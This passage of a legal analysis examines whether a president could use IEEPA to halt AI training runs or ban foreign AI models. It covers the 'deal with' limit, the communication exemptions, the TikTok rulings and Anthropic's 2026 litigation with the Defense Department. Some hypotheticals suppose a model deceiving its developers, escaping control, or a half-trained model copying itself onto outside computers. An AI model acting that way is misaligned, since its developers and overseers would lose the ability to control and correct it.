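A judge who does not use the major questions doctrine, such as Kagan, Sotomayor or Jackson, could still reason this way. But this reasoning requires a serious constitutional doubt, and those three might well see none about IEEPA, because they all joined a decision that made the intelligible principle test look easy to satisfy. Barrett, who also joined that decision, is reluctant to depart from a statute's most natural reading, although she has not proposed abandoning older rules that require doing so. For these four, the constitutional argument would probably add only a little weight to what IEEPA's text and history already suggest.

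Striking the statute down has very little support on the Court. Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, the three dissenters in *Consumers' Research*, wanted tighter limits on delegation. But Thomas and Alito have since joined Kavanaugh's statement that IEEPA limits the president sufficiently, at least for tariffs. Gorsuch is the only justice who has criticized the delegation in the tariff case on this ground, and he objected to the power the president claimed rather than to IEEPA as a whole.

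## What other limits in IEEPA's text would an AI order meet?

If a Gulf state's investment fund owns the data center in Texas, an order to halt training there would meet IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement, but it could still violate two other limits in the statute. Section 1701 lets a president use IEEPA's powers only to "deal with" the threat he has declared, and section 1702(b) excludes certain communications and information from those powers. A judge can enforce both limits without using the major questions doctrine.

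### The "deal with" requirement

Under section 1701(b), a president may not use IEEPA "for any other purpose" than dealing with the declared threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. If he had declared an emergency over foreign spies and then learned that the model was deceiving its developers, he could easily declare a second emergency the same day.

The words "deal with" are a more serious limit. The U.S. Court of International Trade relied on them in May 2025 when it rejected the drug tariffs. The states that challenged those tariffs accepted that drug trafficking was an unusual and extraordinary threat, but argued that taxing ordinary goods did nothing about it. In his orders, Trump had described the threat as the failure of Canada, Mexico and China to do more to arrest traffickers and intercept drugs. His lawyers said the tariffs would pressure those governments to act.

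The judges thought "deal with" implies a "direct link" between an action and the problem it addresses. They wrote that a tax deals with a budget deficit by raising revenue, and a dam deals with flooding by holding back a river. Collecting duties on lawful Canadian goods burdens Canada in the hope that Canada will stop traffickers, but it does not itself stop any. If that were enough, the judges reasoned, a president could justify any measure under IEEPA by calling it pressure.

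The government also argued that tariffs deter smugglers who hide drugs in lawful shipments. The judges rejected this argument because Trump had not identified such smuggling as the threat in his orders.

The trade court contrasted the tariffs with two measures that courts had upheld. Nixon's 1971 surcharge directly affected the trade balance, which was part of the emergency he had declared. The travel restrictions in *Regan v. Wald* kept hard currency out of Cuba, whose government could have spent it on ventures abroad.

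The judges said they were not deciding whether the tariffs were wise or the emergency was genuine. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025) explains that the Yoshida court drew a similar distinction in 1975. That court was reluctant to review the declaration of an emergency but willing to review the president's response. It required a "reasonable relation" between the response and the emergency, which sounds easier to satisfy than a "direct link".

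### What happened to the ruling on appeal

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the result based on the word "regulate", not "deal with". Judge Taranto argued in dissent that the trade court had misread the "deal with" requirement. He pointed out that the phrase "direct link" does not appear in IEEPA, and that "deal with" concerns the effect a president intends, not the type of measure he uses. On his reading, pressure on a foreign government can be an effective way to deal with a threat. Canada and Mexico had taken steps against trafficking soon after Trump announced the tariffs, and he had paused them in response.

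Taranto's best authority was *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, in which the Supreme Court approved of keeping Iran's assets frozen as a "bargaining chip" in the hostage crisis, although nothing was wrong with the assets themselves. The trade court did not discuss that passage.

The Supreme Court majority did not address the "deal with" argument. Kavanaugh's dissent dismissed it as insubstantial in a footnote citing Taranto. No higher court has endorsed the trade court's reasoning, and four appeals judges and three justices have rejected it. A district judge in an AI case could find it persuasive but would not have to follow it.

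Taranto's view still leaves the requirement some force. He wrote that a measure must aim to affect the threat and must not be so overbroad that a court can reliably infer a different purpose. He also cited the requirement as one of the limits that help IEEPA satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. A government lawyer who adopts his view would have difficulty arguing that "deal with" sets no limit.

### Using an AI order as leverage

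The training-halt order would pass even the trade court's test if the declared threat is that the system might escape its developer's control, because halting the run deals with that danger as a dam deals with a flood. The link is weaker if the declared threat is foreign espionage. A halt keeps the company from producing more valuable weights but does not protect the partly trained model already on its servers, so an order to secure the network would address the threat more directly.

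If the San Francisco company refused to admit government inspectors, the president might halt every large training run in the country, including those of eleven other developers, and announce that all of them could resume once the company gave in. The trade court would probably reject this order as leverage, because it burdens eleven companies to influence a twelfth. Taranto's dissent offers the president little help either. He defended measures that affect the interests of foreign actors and induce a foreign country to change its behavior, but he did not consider burdening some Americans to pressure another.

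The government's best reply is that every large run poses the same danger, so the halt deals directly with the danger from each one. Any effect on negotiations with one company would then be incidental. The president would need to make this case in the order itself, because a court might reject an explanation his lawyers thought of later, as the trade court did with the smuggling argument. The reply would be hard to believe if the other eleven companies had already accepted inspectors and still had to stop.

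A president might instead halt all large American training runs until China agrees to limit its own. The halt would be odd leverage because it would burden American companies and give Chinese ones time to catch up. The government could describe it as the opening offer in a negotiation and argue that judges should not assess diplomatic strategy. Under the trade court's view, that argument would be irrelevant, because a strategy can be sound and still not "deal with" the threat. The president would have a better chance under Taranto's view, but he would have to explain how stopping American companies was meant to change China's behavior.

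The president would be using more conventional leverage if he closed the Gulf state's data centers in the United States until it agreed to stop reselling advanced chips to China. The trade court's test might forbid this, but *Dames & Moore* strongly supports it, because the president would be using a foreign state's own property to bargain with that state. Although Roberts called that decision exceedingly narrow, this use of IEEPA is close to what the Court approved there.

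A developer could also argue that the president's stated purpose was not his real one. An importer called Simplified made this argument in one of the earliest tariff lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service. It cited Trump's other statements as evidence that he had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods for reasons unrelated to drugs. An AI company would make the same argument if a president boasted that a halt would punish its chief executive for criticizing him. IEEPA has no rule for what a court should do when a president has both a lawful and an unlawful purpose. A judge reluctant to examine the president's motives could follow Taranto and infer the purpose from the order's breadth.

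### The two exemptions for communication

Section 1702(b) exempts four kinds of activity from the president's powers, and he may not regulate them even "indirectly". The exemptions for humanitarian donations and ordinary travel rarely matter for AI. The other two cover personal communications and informational materials.

The personal communications exemption protects "any postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that does not involve a transfer of anything of value. It has been in IEEPA since 1977. By contrast, the 1917 law from which IEEPA descends gave the president power to censor foreign communications, as Casey and colleagues note.

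The informational materials exemption dates from 1988, when Congress adopted an amendment by Representative Howard Berman to stop trade embargoes from restricting the flow of books, films and similar works. The exemption covers imports of these works from any country and exports to any country. The Treasury Department interpreted it as protecting physical items but not electronic transmissions. In 1990 a federal court in New York accepted that interpretation, which allowed Treasury to stop the broadcaster ABC from paying Cuba for the right to televise the 1991 Pan American Games.

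Congress rewrote the exemption in 1994. It now covers "information" as well as informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and whether or not the transaction is commercial. Congress also added compact disks, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds to the list of examples. The exemption does not cover exports that fall under certain other export controls or acts that the espionage laws prohibit.

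Treasury still reads the exemption narrowly, and its rules for Iran and several other sanctions programs do not exempt materials that are not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. Under this rule alone, an American publisher may buy a finished Iranian novel but may not pay an advance for one the author has yet to write. Treasury makes an exception for prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines. The rules also do not exempt services that help to create or substantially alter a work. After publishers sued in 2004, Treasury issued a general license that permits many ordinary publishing activities, but it kept the underlying rule.

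In *Amirnazmi*, where the engineer's business with Iran had included selling software, the Third Circuit accepted Treasury's rule, deferring to the agency's interpretation as courts then routinely did. The ruling is still precedent in that circuit, but a court elsewhere would now have to decide for itself whether the exemption covers only existing works, a condition that does not appear in the text.

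### The TikTok and WeChat rulings

On 6 August 2020, Trump issued IEEPA orders against the video app TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The Commerce Department then listed the transactions the orders would prohibit. App stores could no longer distribute TikTok or its updates, and American companies would later have to stop hosting the service and carrying its traffic.

Judge Carl Nichols of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., blocked the ban on new downloads on 27 September, hours before it was due to take effect. He concluded that the ban probably violated both exemptions. TikTok's users exchange videos, photographs, art and news across borders, and he considered these informational materials. The government argued that it was regulating transactions between companies, not the videos. Nichols answered that the ban would still restrict the videos indirectly, which IEEPA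 forbids.

The government also argued that the personal communications exemption did not apply, because TikTok profits from its users' activity and so their messages involve something "of value". Nichols thought this reading would nearly eliminate the exemption, since almost every company that carries messages benefits from doing so. He was also not persuaded that the espionage exception applied, because the films and photographs that people share on TikTok are not defense secrets.

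Three people who made a living from their TikTok videos sued separately in Pennsylvania. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all the prohibitions, including those on hosting. She relied on the informational materials exemption and found that short videos resemble the films and artworks that Congress listed. She did not think it mattered that the government had stated no objection to the videos themselves, because the prohibitions would have shut down the service that carried them.

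Nichols blocked the remaining prohibitions on 7 December. He again found that they probably exceeded the president's power under IEEPA, and added that the Commerce Department had failed to consider obvious alternatives to a ban. The government appealed these rulings, but President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021 before any appeals court decided what the exemptions mean.

The WeChat ruling rested on the First Amendment, so it does not help interpret IEEPA's exemptions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the federal court in San Francisco blocked the restrictions on 19 September 2020. For many Chinese Americans, WeChat was in practice the only way to talk to relatives in China, which blocks most alternatives. Beeler found serious questions about whether the restrictions burdened more speech than national security required, since the US government could have taken narrower steps, such as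 keeping the app off official devices.

### Do the exemptions cover AI?

No court appears to have decided whether the exemptions apply to AI models. The question differs for the Shanghai company's chat service, its licensed weights and its free older weights.

**Model weights.** A file of weights is information in the ordinary sense, and the exemption applies regardless of format and whether or not the transaction is commercial. But the government would reply that Congress listed things people read, watch or listen to, while weights are useful only when a computer runs them, which makes them more like machine parts than a film. The executive has treated other software this way, as in the Kaspersky ban. In January 2025 the Commerce Department also classed some unpublished weights as controlled technology, in a rule it abandoned four months later. These actions reflect officials' views but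 do not settle what "information" means. The government's argument about function is plausible, but it is less certain because Congress also listed CD-ROMs, which people used to distribute programs as well as text.

The older weights, which anyone can download for free, are probably the strongest candidate for the exemption. The company has already finished and published them, so Treasury's rule about works not yet in existence does not apply. Researchers study and discuss such files much as they do scientific papers. An American who downloads them is importing them from China, and the exception for controlled exports does not cover imports. The government would still argue that publication does not change what the file does. It could also try to avoid the question by forbidding American websites to host the weights, but Nichols and Beetlestone both rejected restrictions on American companies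 that would have indirectly cut off exempt material.

The chat service is a harder case for a challenger. An American subscriber pays for answers that the model has not yet written, so under Treasury's rule the purchase resembles an advance for an unwritten book. The government could add that the rule also excludes services that create material, and that the company is providing one. A challenger would respond that Congress never required the material to exist in advance. Most of the videos that the TikTok ban would have blocked did not exist when Trump signed the order, and the challengers still won. But TikTok only carried videos that its users made. The Shanghai company's own system produces the answers, so its service resembles a commissioned work more than TikTok's did.

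A subscriber might also claim the personal communications exemption. The subscription fee probably would not defeat the claim, because people also pay for telephone service and Congress explicitly protected telephone calls. The government's better argument is that a communication is "personal" only if there is a person at each end. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet is using a tool. If she asks it to translate a message to her grandmother in Shanghai, the message is a personal communication, but a ban on the chatbot would leave her free to send it another way. TikTok users could also have posted elsewhere, so this argument is not conclusive.

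**Generated text.** A report that a foreign AI model writes and sends to someone in Chicago looks like any other document from abroad. IEEPA does not require informational materials to have a human author, so a ban on importing AI-written reports would be very hard to defend under the exemption. The government's best course would be to ban access to the service and leave finished text alone. Challengers would call that indirect regulation, and a court would have to decide how far the exemption's word "indirectly" extends. It must have some limit, or a sanctioned bank could claim protection because it publishes a newsletter. TikTok existed mainly to share protected material, whereas a chat service may also write software, operate other programs and control equipment. The more an AI system does such things, the stronger the government's case for treating it as something other than a source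 of information.

### How the exemptions affect the three orders

The foreign-model ban is the most open to challenge, because every part of it restricts something that crosses the border. A president could improve its chances in court by exempting published weights and finished text and targeting paid access to models that can carry out cyberattacks. He could then argue that the order restricts what a foreign system does for its customers, not what Americans may read. That argument would be more credible than the government's argument about TikTok, though a judge who followed Nichols might still block the ban as it applies to ordinary conversation.

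The San Francisco company would have trouble using the informational materials exemption against the deployment ban, because the exemption covers only imports and exports and the company's service is entirely domestic. The company could argue that the ban indirectly restricts exports, since its customers send AI-written text abroad. The government would reply that customers can still send whatever they like and have lost only one way of writing it. A company that also served customers abroad would have a stronger claim, unless an export control applied.

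IEEPA's lack of protection for domestic information is a reason to doubt the broad reading of the foreign-interest requirement. If a small foreign shareholding were enough, a president could use IEEPA to stop an American publisher from selling books to Americans, but not from exporting the same books. It is hard to believe that Congress intended this. More likely, the drafters did not exempt domestic sales because they did not think IEEPA covered them. The government's best answer is that Congress did not need to protect domestic booksellers because the Constitution already does.

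Neither exemption is likely to block the training-halt order. A training run in Texas is not an import, an export or a personal communication, and the weights are unfinished. The company may have collected training data from abroad, but the order would let it keep importing that data and would forbid only one use of its chips. If the company had promised to publish the finished weights worldwide, it could argue that the halt is like closing a film studio to prevent the export of a film. The government could answer directly with Treasury's rule on unfinished works. Even a court that rejected the rule might consider the eventual export too remote from the order.

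The First Amendment could protect some of what the exemptions leave out, including service to Americans at home. Customers could invoke their right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about mail from communist countries. A developer could claim that its choices about how a model answers express its own views, but courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The government would defend a ban as a response to what the model can do, not what it expresses. It would cite the Supreme Court's decision upholding the 2024 law on foreign-controlled apps, which rested on the risk of Chinese data collection. That defense is strongest for the training-halt order, which stops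 work on a model before it has an audience, and weakest for a ban on a free model that people mainly use to read and write.

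## How would a court challenge run, and would the order stay in force meanwhile?

Suing the government does not suspend its order. The San Francisco company would have to stop its training run while it went to court, because willfully violating an IEEPA order is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. It would first ask a judge to let the run resume during the case. Because the run lasts only four months, that early ruling could matter more than the final one.

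No American AI developer appears to have challenged an IEEPA order in court. The nearest case is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Defense Department. One court blocked the department's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but another left a very similar measure in force.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic let the Defense Department use its Claude models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop all business with it.

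Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both on 9 March. It needed two lawsuits because one of the statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets a company take its challenge straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Lawfare explained. Anthropic filed the other challenge in a district court in California.

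In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a military system. The department hurt its own case when a senior official emailed Anthropic, the day after the designation became final, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

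The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend Anthropic's designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority thought Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute. But the two courts disagreed about the facts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the Washington judges attributed the designation to failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public statements.

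On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

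The two lawsuits over Hegseth's measures are good evidence of how fast courts move, what they expect the government to prove, and how much depends on which court hears the case. They reveal little about what IEEPA allows, because the measures concerned what the military and its contractors could buy and did not stop Anthropic from training models or selling them to the public.

### Where to file, and whom to sue

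The San Francisco company would start in a federal district court, because IEEPA does not assign challenges to a particular court. The tariff cases belonged in the Court of International Trade because that court has exclusive jurisdiction over suits arising from tariff laws, and Trump had imposed his tariffs by changing the official tariff schedule. The training-halt order would not change that schedule. A challenge to an order banning chip imports might belong in the trade court, which also hears many cases about import embargoes.

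Plaintiffs who win in a court that lacks jurisdiction can lose that victory, as the toy companies did. According to the Supreme Court, the government had asked early on to move their case to the trade court, but Judge Contreras refused.

The company could probably sue in San Francisco, where it has its head office; in Texas, where the data center is; or in Washington, where the officials work. Each choice leads to a different appeals court. After Anthropic's loss, a developer would have reason to avoid Washington.

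The company would sue the Secretary of Commerce rather than the president. Since 1867 the Supreme Court has been unwilling to let judges issue injunctions against a president for his official acts. It also held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. But a judge can forbid the president's subordinates to carry out an unlawful order. In the steel seizure case, the companies sued Truman's commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer. Lin likewise granted relief against the agencies, and Trump was not a party.

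If Commerce writes the halt order, or refuses to certify that the run is safe, the company can challenge that decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. The case is harder if the president writes every detail himself and Commerce only enforces the order. The company would then have to argue that the order is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the president's legal powers. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a president does not violate the Constitution every time he exceeds his authority under a statute. Lin relied on *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's *ultra vires* claim, one of the few claims it lost.

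*Dalton* probably would not bar the company's suit. In that case, the Supreme Court assumed that judges can review some claims that a president has exceeded a statute, though not when the statute leaves the decision to his discretion. In the tariff cases, the courts reviewed orders that Trump himself had issued. The government's better argument is that IEEPA leaves certain judgments to the president alone, including whether there is an emergency.

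### What could a judge review?

Courts have almost always refused to second-guess an emergency declaration. In *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), a company that had sold laser mirrors to the Soviet Union without a license argued that the emergency behind the export rules was not genuine. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, called that a political question. But it said judges may still decide whether a president's emergency measures are within the powers Congress gave him.

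The company would therefore be wise to accept that dangerous AI can be an emergency and instead argue about what the statute means, as the states did when they challenged the drug tariffs. Judges decide questions of statutory meaning for themselves, including whether a 3 percent shareholding counts as "any interest."

The foreign-origin condition is harder to classify. The government would say that the source of a threat is part of the emergency finding, which courts can't review. The company would answer that Congress imposed the condition to limit presidents, which it can't do if a president's word is final. A cautious judge could accept the president's facts and still ask whether they meet the condition. If the president said that foreign spies had tried to steal the weights, the judge would probably believe him and find the condition met. But if he said only that the chips came from Taiwan,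 the judge could accept that fact and still conclude that the threat was domestic.

The president's evidence might be secret. Section 1702(c), which Congress added to IEEPA in 2001, lets the government show classified information to the judge without showing it to the other side. The company could then have to rebut an intelligence report it had never read. In the Ninth Circuit, it would have some protection under a 2012 ruling on Al Haramain, an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury froze. The court held that the Treasury should have considered ways to reduce the unfairness, such as giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. The charity still lost, because the court thought the error had made no difference.

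Secrecy does not help the government if its file contains almost no evidence. In the California case, the department's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The department also dropped its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future update. A president who wanted his order to survive a court challenge would have officials document the danger before he signed it.

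The company could also argue that the government gave it no warning. Lin held that unless there is real urgency, the government must notify an American company, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply. The government could skip these steps if, for instance, a terrorist group might move its money before the government can freeze it. The Washington court found enough urgency in Anthropic's case, partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Evidence that a half-trained model was copying itself onto outside computers would surely be enough too, but a general fear of advanced AI probably would not.

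A challenger who wins only on the ground that the government gave inadequate notice might not be able to restart the training run. When the D.C. Circuit has found only procedural errors in a national security designation, it has sometimes left the designation in place while officials corrected them.

### Would a judge suspend the order?

To get a preliminary injunction, the company must show that it will probably win the case and that it will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest, two considerations that merge when the government is the defendant. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, even before a full hearing.

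On the narrow reading of IEEPA, the company would have a strong case on the merits. It could probably also show irreparable harm. Financial losses usually do not count as irreparable, because a court can award damages later, but the federal government is generally immune from damages in such cases. In its 8 April 2026 order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's losses were irreparable because it had no way to recover them.

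Anthropic still lost that motion. The judges thought "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping courts from telling the military which AI supplier to use during a war. Lin had reached the opposite result, and in her final ruling she found no evidence that the measures would prevent any specific danger to national security.

The San Francisco company doesn't supply the military, so the Washington judges' main reason would not apply to it. The government would have a different and potentially better argument, that no later judgment could undo the damage if the run resumed and the finished model escaped. Even if nothing went wrong, the company might finish the run before the appeal was over, and the government would lose the chance to prevent the model from being created.

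Preliminary injunctions are supposed to preserve the situation until a court can decide the case. That is difficult here, because a halt delays the company's work, while letting the run resume leaves the government less time to act before training finishes. A judge might look for a compromise, such as letting training continue with inspectors on site, the weights disconnected from the internet and no outside use of the model. The judge could also combine the preliminary hearing with the trial and rule on everything within weeks. Much would depend on whether the government had evidence about this run or only about AI in general.

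### Appeals and the cost of waiting

If an appeals court suspends an injunction, the government can still enforce the challenged order. The table compares five challenges to presidential or national security measures, with time measured from the day of filing or, in the steel case, from the day of the seizure.

| Challenge | First ruling | Did the measure operate during the appeal or review? | Final ruling so far |
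|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure (1952) | Blocked in about 3 weeks | Yes | About 8 weeks |
| WeChat restrictions (2020) | Blocked in about 4 weeks | No | None, because Biden revoked the order |
| V.O.S. tariff case (2025–26) | Struck down in 44 days | Yes | 312 days |
| Anthropic in California (2026) | Blocked in 17 days | No | 171 days, in the trial court |
| Anthropic in Washington (2026) | Suspension refused in 30 days | Yes | 200 days, with a rehearing request pending |

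The tariffs stayed in force during the litigation, even though the challengers won in every court. The Federal Circuit suspended the trade court's ruling the day after it came out, and on 10 June 2025 it extended the suspension for the rest of the appeal. District Judge Contreras also put his own injunction on hold. Importers had paid well over $100 billion in duties by the time the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026. The government had assured the courts that it would refund the plaintiffs if they won, which made the suspensions easier to justify.

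The company had about fourteen weeks of training left when the order arrived. If its case took as long as the tariff litigation, it would win about seven months after the run should have ended. By then competitors might have released better models, and the lost time could not be refunded the way a tariff payment can be.

Idle chips would account for some of the company's losses. If it paid $2 billion for them and expects to use them for four years, they lose about $1.4 million in value every day. That comes to about $60 million over the 44 days that the trade court took and more than $400 million over the 312 days before the Supreme Court ruled. These figures exclude staff, electricity and lost sales, but they may still overstate the harm, since an order that stopped only one training run would let the company use the chips for other work or rent them out. Developers also save copies of a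 model as they train it, so the company could resume from the last copy.

The company might seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims by arguing that the government had taken its property for public use. Such claims over IEEPA orders have rarely succeeded. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), a businessman's stock options expired while sanctions on Libya prevented him from exercising them, and the Federal Circuit held that the government owed him no compensation.

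The government does not always get a stay of an injunction while it appeals, or even ask for one. In the WeChat case, the Ninth Circuit refused to let the restrictions take effect during the appeal. In Anthropic's California case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction but never sought an emergency stay. A president who believed that a training run was about to cause a disaster would seek one. If he didn't, the company would cite that as proof that the danger was not urgent.

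### If the order covers every developer

In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), a dispute over birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably have no authority to block a policy for everyone in the country. A judge may give the people who sued complete relief, but no more. Because of this ruling, the Federal Circuit told the trade court two months later to reconsider its nationwide injunction against the tariffs.

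The limit would not hurt the San Francisco company if the order applied only to its own training run. But if the president required a license for every large training run, an injunction for one developer would leave the others bound by the rule, unless they joined the suit or a judge let the company sue on behalf of the whole industry.

Challengers could also use the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts have long set aside unlawful agency rules entirely under the Act, a remedy called vacatur, and the justices in *CASA* did not decide whether that practice may continue. Lin decided that Anthropic was entitled to vacatur of Hegseth's designation. But she noted that vacatur would not help with Trump's own directive to the agencies, so she thought an injunction was also necessary.

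A president could use that gap by writing the licensing rules into his own order instead of leaving them to the Commerce Department, so that there might be no agency rule for a court to set aside. If the San Francisco company then won its case, its competitors could sue the next day and cite the ruling, but they would have to keep their training runs halted until a judge gave them the same relief.
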